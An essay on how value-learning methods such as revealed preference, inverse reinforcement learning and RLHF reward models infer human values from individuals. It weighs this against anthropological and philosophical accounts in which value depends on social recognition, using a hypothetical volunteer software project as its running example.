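# What a Value Learner Must Observe If Value Depends on Social Recognition

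## Learning values from people, and the claim that value needs an audience

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give a machine its goals by inferring them from people, so nobody has to write the goals down in full. A value learner is a system that infers what people value from data about them and uses the result as its goal or standard. A chess program has an obvious score, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but no one has a formula for how well an egg is scrambled, let alone how helpful an answer is. So researchers collect evidence about what people want and fit a score to it.

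Value learners nearly always get their evidence from individuals, through what each person chooses or says they prefer. But some anthropologists argue that people make value by acting, and that it becomes real only when an audience recognizes it. If they are right, a learner that studies people one at a time may be collecting the wrong data, or too little of it.

In a hypothetical volunteer software project, Ana maintains the code by repairing crashes, updating the parts that other programs rely on and testing changes before a release. Ben presents the releases by writing announcements, recording demonstration videos and answering questions on the day. Some users respond with thanks and others with complaints, and the other maintainers respond too. Nobody is paid, so an observer cannot use pay to judge whose work matters.

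### Revealed preference

The oldest of the methods comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could infer consumers' preferences from what they buy, without measuring anything inside their heads. A revealed preference is the ordering an observer attributes to a person based on such choices.

The data are a list of choices, each with the options the person turned down. Suppose Ana spends one free evening repairing a crash when she could have written documentation, and another writing documentation when she could have tidied the website. The economist looks for a ranking that agrees with every choice, and here the ranking is crash, then documentation, then website. If Ana later tidied the website while a crash was waiting, no single ranking would fit, and the economist would have to suppose that her preferences had changed, that she had made a mistake, or that the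 options were not really the same as before.

The result is the ordering, and often a utility function too, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the theorems that justify going from an ordering to a utility function. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that a utility function can represent any preference ordering that obeys certain axioms of rationality.

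Real people are less tidy. Put the same person in the same situation twice and they may choose differently, which a strict ranking cannot explain. The usual repair is the logit choice rule, under which the probability of a choice rises with the exponential of its reward. For two options a and b:

P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / [exp(β·r(a)) + exp(β·r(b))]

Here r is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose repairing a crash is worth 2 to Ana and writing documentation is worth 1. With β = 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so Ana repairs the crash with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. With β = 3 the probability rises to 95%, and with β = 0 it is 50%.

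Much of the AI literature attributes the randomness in Ana's choices to imperfect rationality, meaning that she sometimes chooses wrongly, while economists tend to attribute it to the observer's ignorance. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the same formula follows if Ana always picks what is best for her but has passing reasons that the observer cannot see, provided those hidden reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution. The two explanations then give the same choice probabilities but differ on whether Ana makes mistakes.

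### Inverse reinforcement learning

A test that Ana writes tonight prevents a crash next month, so her choice tonight may have little to do with how much she enjoys writing tests. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, deals with behavior of this kind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL instead infers the reward function that would best explain an agent's observed behavior.

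The data are trajectories, which are sequences of situations and the actions someone took in them. The classic algorithms also need a model of how actions change the situation, and a discount factor that sets how much less a reward counts when it arrives later. One widely used version, maximum entropy IRL, then repeats a series of steps.

1. The designer picks features that might matter, such as crashes repaired, hours spent and questions answered, and gives each a provisional weight. The reward is the weighted sum.
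2. The algorithm works out how someone with those weights would behave. It applies the logit rule, but to the whole prospective worth of each action: the reward now plus the discounted reward that the person can expect to follow.
3. It totals the features that this simulated Ana would accumulate and compares them with the real Ana's totals.
4. Where the real Ana repaired more crashes than the simulated one, it raises the weight on crashes. Then it starts again, until the totals match.

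The final weights describe what Ana appears to care about, and a designer can use them to train a machine that acts on the same priorities in situations Ana never faced. Many reward functions can explain the same behavior, so each algorithm also needs a principle for choosing among them.

The method works well on some real problems. An early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes researchers had held back for testing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, covering how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route recommendations built on it were 16–24% better by the project's measure. Route choice suits the method, though, because a driver's preference for a flat road doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion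 of the drive.

### Reward models

With language models, a value learner usually has only people's preferences among outputs to learn from, not behavior to imitate. A reward model is trained on human judgments, usually comparisons of two outputs, to score new outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, describes the standard method.

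A rater sees a prompt and two answers and marks which is better, often on a five-point or eight-point scale. Training commonly uses only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, because the rater only judged it better than the other one.

The computation rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also suits sports tournaments. Each item i has a hidden strength p, and

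P(i beats j) = p(i) / [p(i) + p(j)]

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Machine learning researchers usually write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which turns the formula into

P(i beats j) = exp(r(i)) / [exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))]

Suppose an AI system drafts two release announcements for Ben, and the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.4. The gap is 1.1, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the first draft 75% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the gap between the scores.

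Training then penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.29 if the rater prefers the first draft, which had a probability of 0.75, and about 1.39 if the rater prefers the second, which had 0.25. The training program adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty across all the comparisons. The reward model is generally an existing language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, starts from a large open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, trains it on human comparisons with this penalty formula, and treats the resulting score as a stand-in for the "quality" of a response.

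Developers then train the main language model to write answers that score highly. The whole procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers also train models using automatic checks of correctness, and AI raters supply some of the comparisons that people once made. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models still comes from humans.

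### One choice at a time

The three methods were developed in different fields but are closely related. With two options and β set to 1, the logit rule and the Bradley-Terry formula are identical. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the connection by treating nearly every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who is approximately maximizing a reward. The set has two members in a comparison and contains everything the person could have demonstrated in a demonstration. Switching off a robot is also a choice in this sense, since the person could have let it continue.

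Each data point is one person's choice or judgment, and the target is a function attributed to that person or averaged over many people. The standard statistical fit, as Rawat and Rust describe it, takes a product over individuals and over the moments at which each one chose. A reward model pools comparisons from many raters into one function, which need not match any single rater's.

IRL treats Ben's users and the other maintainers as part of the environment. Their replies can change the situation in which Ana next acts, much as traffic changes a driver's. A designer could add "thanks received" to the list of features, but the fitted weight would then measure how much Ana likes being thanked, not whether the thanks have anything to do with the worth of her work.

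This way of thinking extends beyond the formulas. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, to find out what the field takes values to be. They began with four papers that each had more than 1,000 citations, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, sorted these by citation count and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two annotators read each remaining paper against a rubric of thirteen questions, including whether the paper defines value, whether it treats values as revealed preferences or as prescribed principles, and whether values show up in individual interactions or form in a collective.

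The review found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% used principles as the basis. About 91% did not specify a particular group of people whose values the system should follow. The review also found that most papers took an individual approach rather than a collective one.

That last finding matters most here but is also the least reliable. The annotators gave the same answer to the individual-versus-collective question 60.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.028, the lowest of the fifteen items in the agreement table. Kappa can be low simply because one answer is much more common than the other. A version that adjusts for this was 0.215, which is still poor, compared with 0.710 for the question about preferences and principles.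 Smart and colleagues report about 85% agreement across the whole rubric, but the fifteen items in their table average closer to 70%.

The sample is also skewed toward preferences, because three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and papers that cite them were likely to be about preferences too. The review is decent evidence that a large and influential body of work leaves "values" undefined and uses preferences in their place. The formulas are better evidence than the count for the claim that the methods are individualist.

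### The argument over preferences

In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues drew together existing objections to the dominant approach, which they called "preferentist" and split into four theses. The first is that people behave roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that rational agents, including machines, maximize expected utility. The third is that aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and the fourth is that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate.

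They reject the first thesis, arguing that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as weighing losses more heavily than gains, which random noise in the formula does not capture. People also construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may hold values that they cannot place on one scale. An agent can be rational without maximizing expected utility, and the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. One person's preferences shift over time and conflict between contexts, so there may be no stable target to match. Treating "human rewards" as the target assumes that preferences are static, complete, free of context and, in their word, "asocial". Aggregating preferences may fail to track people's welfare or what they could accept. They would instead have AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant,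 with everyone affected taking part in negotiating those standards.

The debate has since moved from whether preferences are enough to what should replace or supplement them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference ordering lumps different motives together. If someone puts career before relationships, the ordering is the same whether the motive was ambition or social pressure. They also criticize the newer practice of writing values as plain text, in "constitutions" and specifications, and leaving a language model to interpret them. They propose "thick models of value", structured representations that would separate lasting values from passing wants and make room for shared norms and collective goods. They concede that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

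*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if people form their preferences partly through dealing with an AI system, testing their satisfaction cannot show whether the system respects them or has taught them to want what it supplies. *Position* (2026) also rejects preferentism but doubts that negotiation is the remedy. It argues that coherent and locally legitimate preferences can still harm a society, and that a negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. It therefore proposes a minimum set of non-negotiable standards.

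*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives an individualist account, in which a person's values are psychological facts about how they would judge each outcome if they encountered it. People can therefore value things they have never thought about, such as the absence of a scorpion from the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL loses the structure of a person's reasons. An IRL system that sees a woman get a flu shot may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when her actual goal is to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes modeling how her values depend on one another, so that a learner can infer some of them from the rest. This would be a real improvement in value learning, and it doesn't require values to depend on an audience.

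### The rival claim

All these writers ask how a machine should represent what people value, or which of those values it should serve. The anthropologists' claim, which David Graeber and Terence Turner developed, is about how value comes to exist. People produce worth in activity, but that worth stays potential until it is recognized, meaning that other people take the act, thing, or person to have it, in a way that affects its standing. Realization is the step by which recognition makes this potential worth actual, and the audience is the set of people whose recognition matters for the kind of value in question. Graeber's definition, as Smart and colleagues quote it, makes value the way people represent the importance of their actions to themselves, "as reflected in one or another socially recognized form". On this definition, individuals still do the representing, but they need a form that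 others recognize in which to do it.

Suppose Ana repairs a crash on Tuesday, Ben announces the release on Friday, and the users thank Ben. On the individualist view, Ana's choice on Tuesday and the preferences behind it contain everything a value learner needs to know about what the repair meant to her. Friday's messages mostly provide information about the users. On the rival view, Tuesday's record is incomplete. Whether the repair comes to count as worth doing, and among whom, still depends on whether a user notices that the crashes have stopped, a maintainer knows who fixed them, or a crowd credits the whole release to Ben.

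## Decide what recognition does to value

When users thank Ben on Friday for a release that Ana repaired on Tuesday, the designer of a value learner has to decide how their thanks relate to value. The thanks may be information about what the users like, or something that Ana and Ben want for its own sake. On the anthropologists' account, the thanks turn the potential value of Ana's repair into actual value. On a stronger account, the repair has no value until somebody responds to it. The designer has to choose before collecting any data, because the choice determines what the learner should learn.

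### How activity becomes value

Terence Turner studied the Kayapo of Brazil for about thirty years and built a general theory of value from that work and his reading of Karl Marx. Much of his writing circulated only in manuscript. *Value as the Importance of Actions* (Graeber, 2005), a chapter reissued from a 2002 book, gives the fullest account of how the theory works.

In this reading, Marx wanted to know how much of its creative energy a society puts into each thing, as a sign of how important the thing is to that society. He wasn't trying to predict prices. If Americans spent 7% of their creative energy on making cars in a given year, that share would show how much cars mattered to them. A labor market makes a rough count possible, since employers buy effort by the hour. Nobody buys effort in Ana's project, so there is no obvious way to add it up.

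Turner argued that people in societies without a state spend most of their effort on shaping other people rather than on getting food. They raise children and teach one another how to behave in each new role that comes with age. A theory of value for such societies should therefore start with the making of people.

The simplest case is the Baining, taro farmers in the mountains of Papua New Guinea, whom the anthropologist Jane Fajans studied. They have no chiefs, clans or initiation societies. They regard work, or "sweat", as what separates humans from animals, and gardening as the model of all work. Yet growing food brings less prestige than giving it away. Parents gain more standing from feeding children than from having them, and fostering is so common that nearly every household that cooks has a child to feed. Adults also give each other food constantly. Two men who meet on a road offer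 each other betel nut, and neighbors swap equal amounts of taro before dinner.

The taro swap leaves both families materially where they started, but it maintains the relations within which feeding a child can count as an achievement. Gardening produces potential value, and giving the food to someone realizes it. Graeber separates the two because value involves comparison. Being a good provider means being good relative to other providers, which requires a setting with other people in it.

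An individualist could reply that the Baining simply prefer giving to growing, and the ethnography doesn't rule that out. The Kayapo case is harder to describe in terms of individual preferences, because the people who do the work are not the ones who gain the standing.

A traditional Kayapo village is a ring of houses around a plaza. Each house holds about three generations of a family, and a husband moves in with his wife's parents and defers to them. Turner used the domestic cycle, the time it takes to raise children into adults who can marry, as a standard unit of labor, much as Marx used the hour. In one cycle a couple raises its children. In the next, the couple's daughters and sons-in-law raise children of their own, and their labor gives the older couple its new standing at the head of the household.

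Most of that standing is visible in the plaza. Even a man with no daughters, who can never head an extended household, rises through the village's age grades as the younger generation raises its children. Senior men make formal speeches in the plaza, older women keen, and only chiefs may use a special kind of chant. In great ceremonies, some children receive "beautiful names" and heirloom jewelry. The highest performances combine what Turner called dominance and beauty, the two things that Kayapo value most.

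These names and performances are tokens of value, the perceptible forms in which people recognize worth. They measure worth, though not always in numbers. A child either has a beautiful name or doesn't, chanting ranks above oratory, which ranks above keening, and only something like money shows how many times more valuable one thing is than another. A worker can save a wage for later, but a chant ends when the chanter stops, so its value has to reach an audience and become real to them in the same place.

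People then start to pursue the tokens for their own sake. Graeber (2013), in *It is value that brings universes into being*, gives the example of tokens of honor, which represent the worth of honorable conduct but are also much of the reason people behave honorably. If Ana's project created the title of lead maintainer, the title would represent the worth of maintenance and soon become a reason to do it. People could also easily come to think that the title made the work valuable.

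Graeber thinks this would be a mistake. He writes that "value is not created in that public recognition", because people are recognizing something that was, in a sense, already there. He allows that a ceremony or an exchange is also creative activity and so adds some value, but much less than people usually suppose. Without this distinction between creating value and recognizing it, he could not say that Kayapo elders gather worth that younger people produced, because the worth would originate in the plaza.

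*Value as theory* (Otto and Willerslev, 2013) places Turner and Graeber in one line of thought with Nancy Munn, who reached similar conclusions from kula exchange, the passing of shell ornaments between Pacific islands. Their agreement is some evidence for the theory, but all three were interpreting fieldwork, and nobody has tested whether their accounts predict better than an individualist model. Graeber called his version of Turner idiosyncratic and admitted that the theory had little effect on anthropology. A designer who adopts it is relying on a promising interpretation, not an established result.

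### Four roles for recognition

**Evidence of what individuals prefer.** Here recognition changes what the learner knows, but not the value of the act. Suppose a designer starts with an even chance that users care more about stability than about new features. If they do, they will thank the project for a crash repair with probability 0.6, and if they don't, with probability 0.2. If users thank the project, the chance that they care more about stability rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. If they don't, it falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or 33%. *Social status and economic performance* (Weiss and Fershtman, 1998) similarly describes social status as public information that helps people predict the behavior of someone they deal with only occasionally.

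**Something individuals prefer.** Ana may want the other maintainers to think well of her, quite apart from what their opinion reveals. The economist Gary Becker built this into the standard theory of the consumer. Earlier economists had treated the desire for distinction as a basic human motive, and it had dropped out of view as the theory became more mathematical. In the simplest version that Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, works through, a person produces distinction from two ingredients: goods, x, and other people's opinions of them, R. Some of the good opinion, D, comes from the person's social environment without any effort. The rest, h, comes from what they do to earn it, so

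R = D + h

The person divides an income I between goods and earning regard. With prices p for goods and q for a unit of regard, the budget is p·x + q·h = I. Replacing h with R − D gives

p·x + q·R = I + q·D

Becker calls the right-hand side "social income". It is what the person has, plus what their free supply of regard would have cost them.

Becker measures social income in money, but hours suit an unpaid project better. Suppose Ana has 20 free hours a month, each unit of regard takes her 2 hours to earn, and she would have 4 units even if she did nothing. Her social income is 20 + 2 × 4 = 28 hours. If she wants 7 units, she has to earn 3 of them, which takes 6 hours and leaves 14 for everything else.

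Now suppose her colleagues start to admire her for some unrelated reason, so D rises from 4 to 5 and her social income rises to 30 hours. As long as she wants more of both goods when she is better off, she will use part of the gain for other things and put less effort into earning regard. A learner that watched only her hours could conclude that the project had become less important to her, although the change was in other people's opinion of her. So even on an individualist theory, a designer may need to record how others see Ana.

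**The step that realizes value.** A designer who follows Turner and Graeber has to estimate what an activity produced, how much of that an audience has recognized, and who got the credit. The designer can observe recognition and credit, at least in principle. Estimating what was produced is a serious problem, because Graeber says that creative energy can't be quantified, and hours are a poor substitute. Ana could spend forty hours on a patch that causes more crashes than it prevents. The designer would need another measure, such as the number of crashes avoided, and that measure would determine what counted as potential worth. The theory gives a good reason to look for unrecognized work but no general way to tell whether that work was good.

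Recognition may be **part of what makes something valuable at all**, a position the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern developed from her research at Mount Hagen in Papua New Guinea. In her view, as Graeber's *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value* (2002) explains it, people there don't assume that a person has a unique inner core which others may or may not perceive. A man has many possible identities, such as clansman, brother-in-law and owner of a pig, and someone else brings out one of them by responding to it. Graeber reads Strathern as using "making visible" and "giving value" more or less interchangeably.

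Strathern wrote in a 1987 essay, quoted by Graeber, that value is "constructed in the identity of a thing or person" with the relations around it, and also in the possibility of detaching it from them. A pig represents the marriage of the couple who raised it. If another man persuades the husband to part with it, the pig then represents the relation between the two men. Two lots of fish in a market may look identical to an outsider but differ to the women bartering for them because the fish came from different people. Strathern's chapter *Qualified value* (1992) similarly opens with an early ethnographer's remark that "A thing by itself cannot properly be counted".

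Graeber objects that comparing a fish with its origins shows only that it differs from another fish, not why anyone would want it more. To explain that, one has to suppose that the women compare the origins of different fish. The objection is good, though it comes from a rival. Strathern offered her definition for one part of the world, and in *Response*, a reply to reviewers of her 1988 book, she lists the "false concreteness" of "Melanesia" among their main criticisms. A designer who extended her position to a software project, or to people in general, would be going beyond what she claimed.

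### Goods that need other people

Philosophers have argued for a similar dependence without using ethnography. In a 1990 essay, "Irreducibly Social Goods", the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued against the assumption that every good is ultimately a good for some individual. Moore (2013), in *Charles Taylor's Langue/Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's "Networks of Giving and Receiving"*, illustrates this with Taylor's contrast between national defense and friendship. A household could in theory raise an army that protected nobody else, so defense is a private good that people provide together for practical reasons. Friendship can't exist with only one person. It is good "for us", as Hoipkemier (2018) puts Taylor's point, and not simply for me and for you.

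Taylor made a related argument about culture. A piece of music or a sporting victory can be good in its particular way only against a background of shared understanding. Rothfork stresses in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, that people could not have reached the same goods by other means, so it would be misleading to call the culture a means to them. Nobody can first describe what is good about winning at chess and then look for a way to get it without chess.

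The argument is weaker than it first appears. Vuille (2013), in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, tried to define Taylor's notion precisely, as a social good that nobody can describe as a sum of individual goods, but none of Taylor's own examples fit the definition. Vuille then proposed a narrower idea that covers friendship, love, parties and sporting contests. Each can be good for one person only if it is also good for somebody else. A party is fun for a guest if the other guests are enjoying it, and a race is worth running if the other runners want to win. This dependence is real, but an individualist can describe it by letting one person's enjoyment depend on another's. Vuille admits that this analysis loses the political and moral point of Taylor's essay.

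The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Practice of Value* that values depend on social practices but are not relative to whatever a society approves of. For example, a brilliant chess move depends on the game of chess, which exists because people invented it and kept playing, but the move is just as brilliant if the spectators miss it.

In his lectures, Raz distinguishes two kinds of relativism that people often confuse. Under "local relativism", the right thing to do may vary with local practice, but for reasons that hold everywhere. People should drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France, in both cases because they shouldn't endanger one another. Under "radical social relativism", every standard is valid only where people practice it or where some other social condition holds. Raz rejects the radical version. A designer who agrees with him will want to know which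 practices give an activity its standards, and will treat today's approval as a fallible judgment of whether something meets them. For example, Ana's project might require a repair to remove the cause of a crash without creating a new fault. Whether a repair meets that standard doesn't depend on whether anyone has noticed or praised it.

Three philosophers replied in the same volume, and their wider views would lead a designer in different directions. Christine Korsgaard, who wrote "The Dependence of Value on Humanity", is a Kantian who traces the value of things to the people who value them. Her view would turn the learner's attention back toward individuals. Robert Pippin, who wrote "The Conditions of Value", has defended Hegel's idea that being a free agent depends partly on others treating one as such. Recognition would then affect who counts as a source of values as well as which acts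 have worth. Bernard Williams, who wrote "Relativism, History, and the Existence of Values", had long argued that it makes little sense to judge a way of life so remote that nobody could now adopt it. His argument gives a designer reason not to score one period's work by another's standards.

### Four test cases

#### Good work that nobody notices

Suppose Ana removes a serious fault before anyone runs into it, and tells no one. If recognition is evidence of value, the repair is worth as much as it would be if people knew about it, and the learner just lacks data. The earlier calculation, in which silence lowered the estimate to 33%, doesn't apply here, because it assumed that users knew of the repair. Becker's model gives almost the same answer, except that Ana misses out on any regard she would have enjoyed.

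For Turner and Graeber, the repair is potential value that nobody has realized. This seems a fair description of much maintenance and housework. But the designer still needs an independent reason to think the repair was good, because nobody responds to an unnoticed repair, whether it was useful or a waste of time.

If recognition constitutes value, the repair has no value yet. Strathern could call it a hidden possibility that someone might still bring out. But a learner that aimed only at present recognition would have no reason to encourage such work. It might advise Ana to spend the evening on something more visible, which would be bad advice because the users' software would crash without the repair.

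#### Praise for work not done

Now the users thank Ben for the repair. Their thanks are still good evidence that they dislike crashes, but poor evidence about who prevents them. A learner can separate what the users value from who provides it if it has a record of who changed the code.

Becker's model has more trouble. His formula counts other people's opinions whether or not they are correct, so undeserved praise adds to Ben's distinction just as deserved praise would. An individualist can avoid this by assuming that Ben wants praise only for what he has done. That may be true of Ben, but some people are content with praise they don't deserve.

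In Graeber's theory, the users have recognized real worth but credited it to the wrong person. The theory handles this case best because it separates the source of the worth from the person who receives the credit. Graeber makes the same distinction when he says that Melpa women's labor goes into the pigs that win their husbands a public name.

If recognition constitutes value, it is hard to say what has gone wrong, because the users' response to Ben makes him valuable to them. Strathern does treat a thing's origin as part of its value, so users who learned that Ana had done the work would see the repair in a different relation. But until they learn this, nobody inside the relation has made a mistake that they could recognize as one. Raz can say that the users are mistaken if the project has a practice of crediting authors, because their praise is then wrong by the project's own standards,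 even if every user joins in.

#### Recognition after death

Suppose Ana dies, and ten years later programmers come to regard her design as a classic. A learner that treats recognition as evidence can revise its estimate of how useful the design was.

If recognition is something people want, the answer depends on what it takes to satisfy a want. In Becker's model, people use others' opinions to produce distinction for themselves, which they can't do after they die. But economists and philosophers often say that a preference is satisfied when the world turns out as the person wanted, whether or not they find out. If Ana wanted her design to last, the later admiration satisfies that preference. An individualist has to choose between these accounts, and the choice greatly changes how a learner trained to maximize people's satisfaction will treat the dead.

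Turner and Graeber's view seems to allow for late recognition, since potential worth can become real later, when an audience appears. But Graeber defines value as the way a person's actions take on meaning "for the actor herself", and Ana isn't there to find meaning in her design. Its worth becomes real for the programmers who use it, and perhaps for her family. The anthropologist Michael Lambek's account fits this case better. As Otto and Willerslev summarize it, people give an act lasting value partly by how they tell its story afterward, and that value can quickly disappear if they stop.

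On a strict constitution view, the value of Ana's design began when programmers started to admire it. That is plausible for its status as a classic, which did begin then, but much less plausible for its usefulness to people who had already relied on it for ten years without thinking about it.

#### A false belief that one is recognized

In the last case, Ana believes the other maintainers admire her because she gets a warm message after every repair. But a program sends the messages, and the maintainers barely know who she is.

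A learner that reads Ana's behavior in the usual way would see her choose repairs over everything else and might infer that she enjoys repairing things, when she is working for admiration that doesn't exist. To avoid this error, it would need to know both what she believes the maintainers think and what they actually think. Becker's formula uses their actual opinions, so it assigns Ana less social income than she thinks she has. But if she only wants to feel admired, the messages give her that.

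Graeber wrote in his 2002 book that realizing value always implies "an at least imagined audience", which suggests that Ana's mistaken belief might be enough. But he later wrote that value "can only be realized in other people's eyes", which suggests that it isn't, because Ana has no actual audience.

The Kayapo example suggests how the two could fit together. The Kayapo say a proper village has two halves, each with its own men's house, but every village has split and none has had both halves since 1936. For naming ceremonies they improvise a substitute for the missing half. The complete village exists only in their imagination, but the people watching the ceremony are real and respond to it. An imagined audience can explain why people bother and what the work means to them while they do it, but it can't supply the response. On this reading, Ana's repairs are meaningful to her but their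 worth remains unrealized, and it seems she would see it that way too if she found out about the program.

Ana's case is simple on the constitution view, because no one has recognized her and so no value has come about. A designer who prefers that answer must also accept that the repair nobody noticed had no value.

### What an individualist can absorb

An individualist can accept much more of this than the anthropologists sometimes suggest. The main tool is to let preferences range over whole social situations, including who gets the credit and whether they deserve it. Suppose Ana rates four outcomes as follows:

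- She makes the repair and gets the credit: 10
- She makes the repair and nobody gets the credit: 6
- She doesn't make the repair but gets credit for it: 2
- She doesn't make the repair and gets no credit: 0

Deserved credit is then worth 4 to her and undeserved credit 2, while the repair itself is worth 6 even if no one hears of it. The same method can represent a wish to be remembered, a dislike of flattery, or a friendship that is good for each friend only if it is good for the other. An individualist who describes the outcomes in enough detail can find numbers to fit almost any consistent set of choices. An experiment on Ana's choices alone is therefore unlikely to prove that her values aren't preferences of this kind.

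But to list the four outcomes, somebody has to know what counts as Ana "getting the credit" in this project. It might be a line in the release notes, a title, or just the other maintainers knowing that she did it. That depends on how the group behaves and can't be learned from Ana's preferences. The individualist therefore ends up collecting many of the same records as the anthropologist, although for a different purpose.

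The individualist also can't account for two points just by adding more detail. The first is where preferences come from. If people value maintenance partly because the project rewards it with a title, a function fitted to their present choices will treat the desire for the title as given. It won't predict what they would want if the project honored something else. An individualist could add a model of how preferences change, but that model would have to include the group's tokens and who awards them, which is most of what Turner and Graeber wanted.

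The other concerns cases where nobody complains. Suppose young Kayapo couples think elders should have the standing that the couples' work helps to produce. Everyone's preferences about credit are then satisfied, so an individualist who looks only at preferences has no objection. Graeber still objects, because some people are gathering worth that others produced. He quotes Turner's view that people create values through the way they organize their work but "remain unaware that they do so". If Turner is right, asking them won't reveal this either.

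The individualist has a strong reply here, which is that a theory that allows everyone in a community to be wrong about the source of their own values gives a lot of power to whoever claims to know better, in this case a machine and its designer. Strathern made a similar objection to Marxist accounts of Mount Hagen, arguing that they assumed a right "to determine the value of one's product" which people there did not assume. Economists have had a similar dispute over merit goods, which a government supports even though people would not buy enough of them. According to Desmarais-Tremblay (2021), many economists tried to justify such goods in individualist terms, by pointing to poor information, irrationality or effects on other people's feelings. Richard Musgrave thought these justifications were incomplete, and came to explain merit goods by a community's common values.

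A designer can treat recognition differently for different kinds of value. Users want software that works whether or not they know who wrote it, so for that purpose recognition is best treated as evidence, and Ana's and Ben's own wish for regard as one of their preferences. The realization view is most useful where credit doesn't match the work, because a designer who adopts it will look for the work separately. Recognition is part of holding a position such as lead maintainer or author of record, so the constitution view is right about those positions. But if the designer extended that view to the repair itself, the learner couldn't tell good work from popular work.

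| Role of recognition | What the learner should estimate | Minimum data |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of preferences | What each person prefers | Choices or judgments, with the options available; responses to each act, and whether the people responding knew of it |
| Something people prefer | Each person's preferences over outcomes that include credit and other people's opinions | Choices in which the work and the recognition vary separately; the opinions others hold, and what the person believes those opinions are |
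| Realizes value already produced | What an activity produced, how much of it an audience has recognized, and who got the credit | Who did the work; a measure of its effects that doesn't rely on praise; the audience's later responses and any tokens it awards |
| Constitutes value in a relation | The worth that an act, thing or person has for particular others | Who the parties are, how they were related before, and how each responded |

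## Work out what choices alone can show

The learner will need records of recognition as well as choices, partly because different motives can lead to the same choices. A designer can often separate the motives by watching what people choose under other conditions. But people choose before anyone responds to them, so observing more choices won't reveal how others responded. A designer will be tempted to leave records of recognition until later because choices are easier to record. The project's version history already shows what Ana worked on and when, but nobody keeps a list of the users who noticed.

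### Many rewards fit the same behavior

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would single out one value for it. More data helps a learner that has too little, but if the quantity is unidentifiable, no amount of the same kind of data will settle its value.

Inverse reinforcement learning has had this problem from the start. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity has two causes. A reward of zero for everything makes all behavior optimal, including whatever the person did. Shifting or rescaling rewards also leaves behavior unchanged, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations always lead to the same behavior as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can remove these ambiguities, but they matter little. The serious kind is experimental ambiguity, which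 arises when two rewards would lead to different behavior in some environment, but not in the one the researcher observed.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how large this ambiguity is for someone who follows the logit rule. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, and T(s′|s,a) the chance that the action leads to situation s′. The discount factor is γ, and λ measures how random the choices are. Pick any numbers v(s) at all for how good each situation is in the long run. Then exactly one reward function fits both those numbers and the behavior:

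f(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s,a)·v(s′)

With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The behavior provides only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each situation.

Suppose Ana repairs crashes 73% of the time and writes documentation otherwise, so her log-odds of repairing are 1. Repairing leaves the project stable, and writing documentation leaves it unstable. Set λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let Δv be how much better a stable project is for her in the long run than an unstable one. Then the immediate reward of repairing, compared with documentation, is 1 − 0.9·Δv. If Δv is 0, she enjoys repairing more, by 1. If Δv is 1.11, she enjoys the two tasks equally and repairs more often only because of what follows. If Δv is 2.22, she enjoys repairing less, by 1.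 Her behavior is the same in all three cases. Since thanks usually arrive later, Δv includes Ana's wish for them, along with everything else a stable project brings her.

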